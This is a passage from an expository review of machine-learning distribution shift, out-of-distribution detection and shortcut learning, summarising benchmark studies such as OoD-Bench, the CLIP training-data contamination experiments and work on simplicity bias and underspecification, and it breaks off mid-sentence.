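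Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the attribute gives no information about the class and 1 when it determines the class. For equal numbers of cows and camels, with 8% of each on the unusual ground, the normalised mutual information is about 0.60. They measure imbalance by normalised entropy, which is 1 when all classes or attributes are equally common and 0.24 for two classes in a ratio of 96 to 4. For attribute generalisation, they check whether any group in the test set is missing from the training set.

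They then trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets, and compared worst-group accuracy. One experiment treated each network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier that turns the features into an answer. Compared with ordinary training, rebalancing the classifier's training data gave an average gain of 8.1 for spurious correlation and 11.9 for class imbalance, no gain for attribute imbalance, and a loss of 0.4 for attribute generalisation. Rebalancing the feature extractor's training data instead helped only with attribute imbalance, by 1.1.

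The results are less consistent on individual datasets. The table shows results for DFR, the method with the highest average score in the comparison. DFR keeps the features from ordinary training and retrains only the classifier on balanced data. The last column gives the best result among the 16 alternatives to ordinary training in the main results.

| Dataset | Types present | Smallest group | Ordinary training | DFR | Best method |
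|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 0.3% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 1.2% | 69.1% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 0.9% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 8.6% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 85.1% |
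| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 4.2% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Attribute imbalance | 0.7% | 66.4% | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 2.6% | 68.6% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| Living17 (animals) | Attribute generalisation | Not given | 27.7% | 26.3% | 33.1% |

DFR gained 16 to 34 points on the first three datasets and lost a little on all the others. The type of shift seems to matter, since the size of the smallest group doesn't explain this difference by itself. MultiNLI's smallest group is smaller than those of Waterbirds and CelebA, yet no method gained more than 0.4 points on MultiNLI.

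It is less clear whether the gains on spurious correlation are separate from the gains on class imbalance. In these runs the methods had no attribute labels, so those that normally balance groups could balance only classes. Waterbirds and CelebA have class imbalance as well as spurious correlations, so correcting the imbalance may account for some of the gains on these datasets. On MetaShift, where spurious correlation is the only type of shift present, DFR did not help. Yang and colleagues also conclude that existing methods have made no progress on attribute generalisation. This fits the general pattern but not every dataset, since one method gained 5.4 points on Living17.

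### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues' *OoD-Bench* (2022) proposes a simpler division that covers domain shifts as well as shifts between groups. Diversity shift comes from features that occur only in training or only in use. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but whose link with the label changes. Both definitions concern only features that, like Zhang and colleagues' non-core factors, do not determine the label. They also assume that each class is as common in use as in training.

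Let p be the training distribution, q the distribution in use, and z a value of such a feature. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values that occur in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both

where the sum runs over the classes. Each measure lies between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

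Suppose half of the training photographs show grass and half sand, and 92% of the animals stand on their usual ground. In use, 40% of the photographs show grass, 40% sand and 20% snow, and only 75% of the animals on grass or sand are on their usual ground. Snow contributes a diversity shift of ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. Grass and sand together contribute a correlation shift of √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.34, or about 0.15.

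Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether a labelled image comes from the training set or the test set. In doing so, the network learns features that differ between the sets. They then estimate how often each feature value occurs in each set, separate the values found in only one set from those found in both, and approximate the two integrals.

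The method was tested on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Reversing the link between colour and label in the test set gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67, which fell to zero as the link was brought back in line with the training set. Diversity shift was zero throughout. Adding blue to the test digits while keeping the link the same raised diversity shift to 0.93 and left correlation shift at zero.

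Most of the measured datasets had mainly one kind of shift. It was mostly diversity shift in Camelyon17 and PACS (a collection of photographs, cartoons and other pictures), and mostly correlation shift in Colored MNIST and a modified version of CelebA. ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, had a noticeable correlation shift even though its images look much like the originals.

Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for OOD data. A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the methods that did best on either kind of shift, along with IRM, which had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST.

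| Method | Total on four diversity-shift datasets | Total on three correlation-shift datasets | Accuracy on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 28.6% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 50.7% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 60.2% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 56.3% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 | 32.5% |

No method beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift. This suggests that a benchmark with only one kind can misrepresent how well a method generalises, and it supports treating the two as different problems.

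The evidence that each kind of shift has its own best methods is weaker. VREx and GroupDRO have positive totals only because of their results on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset on which Ye and colleagues used test data to choose between versions of each model. RSC was the most accurate method on NICO, a more realistic dataset with mostly correlation shift, but it also tied for the best total on diversity shift. Methods could also earn points for tiny differences in accuracy, as SagNet did on PACS with 81.6% against 81.5%.

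Results from WILDS suggest that it also matters whether the new data comes from one domain or several. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) tested methods in which a model continues to train on its own predictions for new, unlabelled data. These methods could help when the shift was systematic, as in Camelyon17, where all the test images came from one new hospital. Results were weaker on other datasets, and the paper suggests this is because their test data mixed several domains, so the model had no single change to adapt to.

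## When is an input out of distribution?

Researchers describe both whole datasets and single photographs as "out of distribution" (OOD). The phrase has at least four meanings, and a photograph can be OOD in one sense but not another.

| Meaning of OOD | Example for a cow-and-camel classifier |
|---|---|
| The data in use have a different joint distribution from the training data | Photographs from a customer who keeps more camels |
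| The input lies outside the support of the training distribution | A cow at night, if every training photograph shows an animal by day |
| The input belongs to a class that is absent from training | A llama |
| The input looks unlikely | A badly overexposed photograph of a cow |

Tamang and colleagues use the broadest definition, under which any difference in the joint distribution counts. An ordinary photograph of a camel on sand is then OOD if it comes from the customer with more camels, even if the training set contains thousands like it. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count an input as OOD only if it lies outside the region that the training distribution covers.

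Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, call an input OOD if it differs "significantly" from the training inputs, a definition that sets no threshold. Their examples from self-driving cars include a kangaroo (a class absent from the training data), a car with a large bullbar (an unusual member of a familiar class) and familiar objects in unfamiliar weather.

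The term "semantic shift" is no more settled. It usually refers to new classes, but the formal definitions differ.

| Source | Definition of semantic shift | Does it include a higher share of camels? | Does it include a new rule for labelling photographs of both animals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang and colleagues | A change in P(Y\|X) | Only if some photographs are ambiguous | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | A change in P(Y), often from new or altered classes | Yes, taken literally | Yes, if it changes how common the labels are |
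| Jaziri and colleagues | The appearance of classes absent from training | No | No |

All of these authors count the llama as out of distribution, but it fits awkwardly under the definition based on a change in P(Y|X). If llamas never occur in training, the training distribution doesn't define P(Y|X) for photographs of llamas, so we can't say that it changed.

### What a single photograph can show

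Suppose 10% of the photographs from the old source were taken at dusk, compared with 50% of the customer's. A dusk photograph arrives from an unknown source. If half of all incoming photographs come from the customer, the probability that this one does is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If only 1% come from the customer, it is about 5%. So to say which distribution a photograph came from, we need to know what the other distribution looks like and how often inputs come from it.

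A batch of photographs is more informative than a single one. If 50 out of 100 were taken at dusk, the batch almost certainly didn't come from the old source alone, even if no single photograph is unusual.

An input outside the support of the training distribution is out of distribution, because it cannot have come from the training distribution. But developers have only samples from that distribution, and almost every new photograph differs from all of them in at least one pixel. To judge whether an input is outside the support, they must make assumptions about which differences matter.

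An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The score might come from the classifier's confidence, the distance to the training examples in the model's internal features, or an estimate of how probable the input is. Probability alone can mislead, because a highly probable input can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but seeing that sequence would be a reason to suspect a different coin, because typical sequences have about 60 heads.

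Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier result to prove a more general limit. If different inputs can share the same score, then some other distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training distribution. A detector based on that score flags inputs from those distributions no more often than it mistakenly flags inputs from the training distribution.

For example, suppose that photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand score 1, that photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass score 2, and that each of these four kinds makes up a quarter of the training set. If a customer sends no camels on sand but twice the proportion of cows on grass, the distribution of photographs has changed, but half still score 1 and half still score 2.

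The result rules out a single score that works against every possible shift, so the designer of a detector has to assume something about the kind of shift to expect. It doesn't rule out a score that picks out llamas, because the distributions in the proof differ from the training distribution only in how common familiar inputs are.

Jaziri and colleagues also tested several detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10, using altered CIFAR-10 images, pictures of butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated these inputs well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the scores for the different kinds of OOD input overlapped heavily, so a high score could mean either a familiar object in an altered image or an object of a new class. Their method, DISC, takes several measurements while an image generator removes noise from the input step by step, and it distinguished the kinds better.

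### Detecting OOD inputs and classifying them correctly

OOD detection means recognising that an input is unfamiliar, while OOD generalisation means giving the right answer anyway. Li and colleagues associate detection mainly with new classes, and generalisation with familiar classes whose appearance has changed. If a classifier has a class for cows but none for llamas, it can still label a cow at night correctly, but the best it can do with a llama is decline to answer.

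Suppose a customer sends 800 daytime photographs of cows and camels, 150 night photographs of the same animals, and 50 photographs of llamas. The classifier is right on 95% of the daytime photographs and 90% of the night ones. With these invented figures, three ways of using a detector give the following results.

| Photographs the detector withholds | Answers given | Wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
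|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 105 | 0 |
| Night photographs and llamas | 800 | 40 | 135 |
| Llamas only | 950 | 55 | 0 |

If all the training photographs were taken by day, the detector that withholds both night photographs and llamas perfectly separates inputs outside the training support from those inside it. But compared with the detector that withholds only llamas, it loses 135 correct answers and prevents 15 more mistakes. That may be worthwhile in a hospital but wasteful on a farm. Tamang and colleagues argue that models should be able both to generalise and to reject inputs, but a detector's benchmark score does not show whether a model should answer or reject a given input.

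### Removing close matches from CLIP's training data

Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training data, so it can stop being OOD for newer models. Researchers built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, to test models trained on ImageNet's photographs. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. It did unusually well on both test sets, but its training data might have included many similar pictures.

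Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied this using LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

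To find out how much these images mattered, the team retrained CLIP without them. They started with about 200 million LAION images that remained after repetitive ones were removed, and added ImageNet's training set. For each image in six test sets, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. This removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the total, and left data that were no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

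| Test set | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 50.2% | 44.1% |

Most of the performance remained. Based on the trend among models trained only on ImageNet, a model with about 68% accuracy on ImageNet should reach only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Close matches to the test images therefore could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

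The experiment removed most of the sample contamination, meaning copies or close matches of particular test images in the training data. It did not remove domain contamination, meaning training images that share the test images' style but show something else. For example, if a test image is a sketch of a dog, deleting its close matches can leave many sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured true OOD performance. They doubted that anyone could clearly define the domain of sketches, and asked whether it should include tattoos or small sketches on objects in photographs.

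### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

A year later, a team with some of the same members drew such a boundary based on texture (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They classified images with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages, pictures consisting mainly of text and other unclear cases counted as ambiguous.

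They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train CLIP-based domain classifiers. Because missing even a small share of drawings could let through millions of images, they set the classifiers to accept an image only at high confidence. On validation images, 98% of those accepted as natural were natural, and precision was also 98% for renditions, but the classifier for natural images accepted only about 41% of the natural images.

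This procedure selected about 57 million natural images from the 200 million to form LAION-Natural, and about 16 million renditions to form LAION-Rendition. The classifiers also showed that domain contamination remained in the 2023 experiment's pruned training set, where at least 6.4% of the images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and, for comparison, on a random sample of LAION of the same size. They also swapped some of the natural images for renditions. The results below are averages over several test sets, from which the team had removed images from the wrong domain.

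| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by 21.8 percentage points, losing more than half its original value. Accuracy on natural images rose slightly, so LAION-Natural was not worse training data overall. Adding renditions restored the accuracy even without the ambiguous images that the filtering had also removed, so the absence of those images does not explain the drop. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, although nobody has repeated the experiment at the full size of CLIP's original training data.

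The measured drop could be slightly too small, because some renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural and would have helped the model. On a separate set of LAION test images, the classifier for natural images had a precision of 95% rather than 98%.

Some of what CLIP learns from photographs carries over to drawings, but much less than its original scores suggested. The model trained on LAION-Natural did much better than chance at sorting renditions into hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that training on web data creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation.

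The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needed training pictures in a similar style to the test images, but not close matches to them. By the broadest definition, ImageNet-Sketch is still OOD for a model trained on LAION, because sketches make up the whole test set but only a small part of the training data. But sketches are not a new domain for that model, so the change is closer to a subpopulation shift, in which a familiar group becomes more common.

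### Testing models whose training data are unknown

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data or retrain the model on data without drawings. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to identify OOD inputs for such models from other models' mistakes. Their benchmark is for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It uses common objects in everyday photographs and street scenes from four existing datasets.

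Each item pairs an image with an object that the dataset's annotators marked in it, such as a book in a living room. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well the image matches the object's name. A model flags the pair if the match is very weak, or if the name of something absent from the image matches better. Pairs that both models flag go into a hard set, OOD-H, and pairs that only one flags go into an easier set, OOD-S. People then check a sample of the items.

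Lin and colleagues expect these items to be either objects unrelated to the main subject of the image or odd versions of familiar objects, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. They describe the data as covariate shift because it contains no new classes, but they also call it "semantic OOD".

The vision-language models then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 92.0% on items treated as ID, 73.4% on OOD-S and 65.1% on OOD-H. Google's Gemini fell from 91.1% on ID items to 63.5% on OOD-H. The benchmark finds questions that these models answer badly, but it is less clear that they do so because the questions differ from their training data.

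For open models, Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They applied the same selection procedure to training images from COCO, one of the four datasets, and checked the text attached to those images in the training data of 50 models. They counted an image-object pair as OOD if none of the image's captions, conversations or other annotations mentioned the object. For 49 of the 50 models, they concluded that the text mentioned the object in less than 5% of the pairs.

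This shows that the training text for those particular images rarely mentioned the objects, but the models may still have trained on similar objects in other images. A photograph of a cow on grass taken yesterday would also have no matching text in the training data, so it would count as OOD by the same test. As in the first CLIP experiment, the check covers particular samples and doesn't establish whether the training data included the wider domain. The 50 models also come from only 14 families, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

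For closed models, Lin and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as evidence that the inputs are out of distribution. They show that the drop is statistically significant and similar in size to the drop in two open models. This is close to circular, because they chose items that were difficult for CLIP and BLIP-2. Difficult items from the training distribution would also lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't show that the inputs are out of distribution.

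They anticipate this objection and compare OOD-H with a set of difficult COCO examples chosen using a separate object-detection program. Only 206 of the 5,079 COCO items in OOD-H also appear in the comparison set. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse on OOD-H than on the other difficult examples, while LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, did much better on OOD-H (74% against 57%). Across nine models, accuracy fell more uniformly on OOD-H.

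The comparison shows that the two procedures select different items, but both could be selecting difficult in-distribution items. Some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, use a version of CLIP to process images, so they may share CLIP's weaknesses. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models changed the tested models' accuracy by only about two points, but those replacements also learned by matching images with text.

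Wrong labels could add to the problem, as they did for the ImageNet images that every classifier in Guo's study got wrong. Selecting pairs that two models both label differently from the annotators could also concentrate annotation mistakes, and checking only a sample of the pairs would leave many of those mistakes in place.

A sounder procedure would select test inputs by a property that doesn't depend on any model's mistakes, such as drawing style, and then check whether the training data contain inputs with that property. Researchers could do both with LAION. If they don't have access to a closed model's training data, they can measure how much accuracy falls on drawings or background objects, but they cannot establish that those inputs are OOD.

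## What is a shortcut, and when does relying on one cause failure?

Which test inputs a model gets wrong depends on both how they differ from the training data and which features the model uses. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as the link between cows and grass. By this definition, a model could use a shortcut for years without failing, but some other definitions require that the rule fail on OOD data.

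### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that kept this arrangement. On images where location no longer depended on shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it must have been using location.

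They sort the rules that a model could learn into four sets, each of which lies inside the one before.

| Set of rules | Example of a rule that is not in the next set |
|---|---|
| All possible rules | Answer "star" if the image contains a white pixel (wrong for every moon) |
| Rules that fit the training data | Look the image up in a list of training images |
| Rules that also pass an ID test | Use the location, or count the white pixels (the stars are larger) |
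| The intended rule | None, because this is the last set; here the rule is to use the shape |

An overfitted model fails the in-distribution (ID) test, while a model that uses a shortcut, such as location or the number of white pixels, passes it. Location, pixel count and shape all fit the training images equally well, so the network could not have inferred from those images which rule its developers wanted. A network's design can sometimes rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location, because it searches for the same patterns in every part of an image.

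### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounders

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives more formal definitions. A task maps input features to a target, such as a label, and some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is. In the stars-and-moons images, for example, location predicts the label perfectly, but the correlation is still spurious.

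The survey's main example is Waterbirds, where the task is to classify photographs as showing waterbirds or landbirds by looking at the bird. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so they would appear more often against watery backgrounds even in a random sample of the world's birds. The survey calls such a correlation world-induced. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people collected the data. If the only signed photographs in a dataset happen to show waterbirds, the signature predicts the label in that dataset but not in the world.

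This difference affects how long a shortcut is likely to keep working. A model that relies on water will still do fairly well in most places where birds live and fail mainly on the exceptions, whereas a shortcut based on signatures will stop working as soon as the photographs come from a different source.

Writers often use several related terms as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | Meaning | Waterbirds example |
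|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | A link in the data between the label and an irrelevant feature | Waterbirds tend to appear in front of water |
| Shortcut | A learned rule that relies on such a link | The model labels any bird in front of water a waterbird |
| Clever Hans behaviour | Another name for the use of a shortcut | The same |
| Confounder | A common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate | The bird's characteristics, which affect both its habitat and its label |

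Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, was reading the questioners' facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

"Confounder" is the most confusing of these terms. Many machine-learning papers use it for the irrelevant feature, such as the water. In the causal sense, the confounder in Waterbirds is the bird itself, which is the feature the model should use. The survey therefore recommends using the word only in its causal sense.

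Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a purely statistical definition, in which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the target that the core features lack in training, but no such information in use. This definition covers a set of blurred photographs in which the background helps to identify the bird, but not the example of stars and moons. Shape alone determines the label in that example, so location adds no information and would not count as spurious, even though the network relied on it.

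### Two objections

One objection is that "intended" depends on the user. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that someone might want to classify birds by habitat, which would make the background relevant and the bird's features spurious. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. This is a shortcut for a doctor who wants a diagnosis, but a planner could reasonably use it to forecast the number of cases at the same hospitals.

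This makes the label "shortcut" relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary. Error rates also depend on someone's decision about which answers are correct. Once a developer has written down which features should matter, whether the model depends on others is a factual question. But people often can't write these features down. Nobody has a complete list of the features that make an animal a cow, which is why developers train a model. They can more easily name a few features that should not matter, such as the grass.

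The other objection is that some definitions of a shortcut are circular. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that perform well on in-distribution tests and fail on out-of-distribution tests. Under this definition, "shortcuts cause out-of-distribution failure" is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

Under this definition, whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on the choice of test. Counting white pixels works perfectly on stars and moons in new locations but fails when their sizes vary. The shape rule would fail too if the test images were blurred enough. Geirhos and colleagues seem aware of this problem, because they write elsewhere in the paper that generalisation is not itself part of shortcut learning, only the usual way of discovering it.

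Defining a shortcut by the features a model relies on, rather than by the failures they cause, avoids circular reasoning. Researchers can test for reliance by, for example, replacing the background in a photograph of a bird and leaving the bird unchanged. The edited photograph is OOD, but if the model's answer changes, the model relies on the background wherever it is deployed. Researchers can then test separately whether that reliance raises the error rate.

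### Simplicity bias

Relevant and irrelevant features often predict the label about equally well in training, and models often use the irrelevant ones. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Standard training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a model in small steps to reduce the loss.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. The location rule for stars and moons needs only one piece, because a network can add up the brightness of the top-right and bottom-left quarters, subtract the brightness of the other two, and check the sign. Recognising a shape takes more than a weighted sum of pixels.

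To test which features networks rely on, Shah and colleagues built images from two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. After training on 50,000 such images, the networks depended entirely on the digits. Shuffling the photographs among the test images made no difference, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance.

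The bias can even lower accuracy on ID data. Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the simplest feature allows at most 95% accuracy at the default setting and each more complex feature allows 100%, but the networks still relied on the simplest feature.

Later work suggests that the effect is strong but not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some networks trained on the same images of digits and vehicles do use the vehicles. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a spurious feature comes to dominate in one simple nonlinear task, but the proof covers only the strongest possible spurious correlation.

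Simplicity bias can also steer a model away from a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a training method that learns different features more evenly, on handwritten digits with an added pixel that reveals the label. SGD generalises better when the pixel is faint and the digit is the dominant feature, but when the pixel is bright, SGD favours it and Muon does better.

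### How much data it takes to abandon a simple rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a way to send the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes. Leaving out a constant, the expected cost is

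cost = L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfections cost. A simple rule has a small L, so it wins when N is small. A more accurate rule has a small D, so it wins when N is large.

Suppose, for example, that shape identifies every animal correctly, while the background is right 92% of the time. Then D is 0 for shape and about 0.40 for the background. If the shape rule takes 8,000 more bits to describe, the background rule needs fewer bits in total up to about 20,000 photographs. If the background is right 99% of the time, its D falls to 0.08, and the shape rule needs fewer bits only after about 100,000 photographs.

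Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark at the edge. They varied how predictive and how complex the features were, and measured the training set sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

Networks relied on the digit's shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they shifted to the watermarks. The watermarks came from collections of arbitrary patterns that differed between data sources, so a network had to memorise many of them before they were useful. They were then more predictive than shape, but only for the sources in the training data. Adding data can therefore remove one shortcut and later lead a network to rely on another.

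### Geometric and statistical skews

Models learn to use the background even when the relevant feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly, so simplicity bias doesn't explain every shortcut. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) used deliberately easy tasks to study why models do this. In these tasks, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and checks the sign, can separate the classes perfectly without the spurious feature.

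The smallest such task has four kinds of example: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Shape and ground each take one of two values, and shape always matches the label. A max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, ignores the ground in this task, however strongly the ground correlates with the label. But when Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued "background colour" to handwritten digits, a max-margin classifier's accuracy on data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the correlation in the training data grew.

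They traced the difference to a geometric skew. Because cows vary, a larger sample is likely to include more that are hard to recognise, so a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples by shape. Suppose 9,200 of 10,000 training animals stand on their usual ground. A classifier can use shape for all 10,000, or it can use the ground for the 9,200 and need shape mainly for the 800 exceptions. The second option needs smaller weights overall. With the margin held fixed, the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights, so it uses the ground as well as shape.

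Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature, w, satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

when that feature takes the values +1 and −1 and every training example must get a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. If exceptions are rare and r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse the answer for a cow that had only just reached 1. If exceptions are common and r is 0.8, w is at most 0.25.

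The other cause, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Early in training all examples have a similar loss, so each step adds weight to whatever correlates with the label on average, including the ground. Later steps very slowly reduce the weight on the ground relative to the weight on shape. In tasks without a geometric skew, the relative influence of the ground shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million. The stronger the correlation between the ground and the label, the more influence remains at any given time.

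To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, with a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the boundary can go, so this created a statistical skew without a geometric one. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

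For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the proofs also show that the classifier does not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes in harder tasks. They also describe a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using mostly bluish photographs and some greenish ones, with no link between colour and animal. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test photograph was greenish. They attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not notice by looking at the photographs.

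### Underspecification

Sometimes several rules fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh ID data. Minor details, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, then determine which model the developer gets.

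A structural failure occurs when the most accurate rule on in-distribution data has to use a spurious feature. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case a model that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that uses the intended rule could score just as well as models that use other rules, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

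Retraining the same model several times helps to distinguish a structural problem, which should affect every copy in a similar way, from underspecification, which makes the copies differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random numbers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

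They also measured reliance on a specific shortcut in BERT, a language model from 2018. They pretrained it five times and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. One test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, for various professions. The more a model relies on gender stereotypes, the more closely its ratings follow the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. Some copies therefore relied on the stereotype much more than others, even though they all learned from the same data containing it.

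Developers' choices, as well as chance, affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. One of their datasets was a version of stars and moons in which 10% of the training images broke the link with location. Across this and other datasets, networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on the shortcut. The researchers suggest that large steps make a network confident early on, so its mistakes on the exceptions produce a very high loss, and the following steps mostly go towards correcting those mistakes.

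Some available shortcuts seem to have little effect. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a background sound accompanied the target, such as wind with birds or laughter with applause. For several pairs, the classifiers found fewer of the target sounds without the background sound, as we would expect if they had learned the shortcut. Removing the clock that accompanied dogs had no such effect.

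### A model with two features

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives exact conditions for learning a shortcut and for failing because of it. The model is small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1, equally often. The classifier sees two features, each also +1 or −1:

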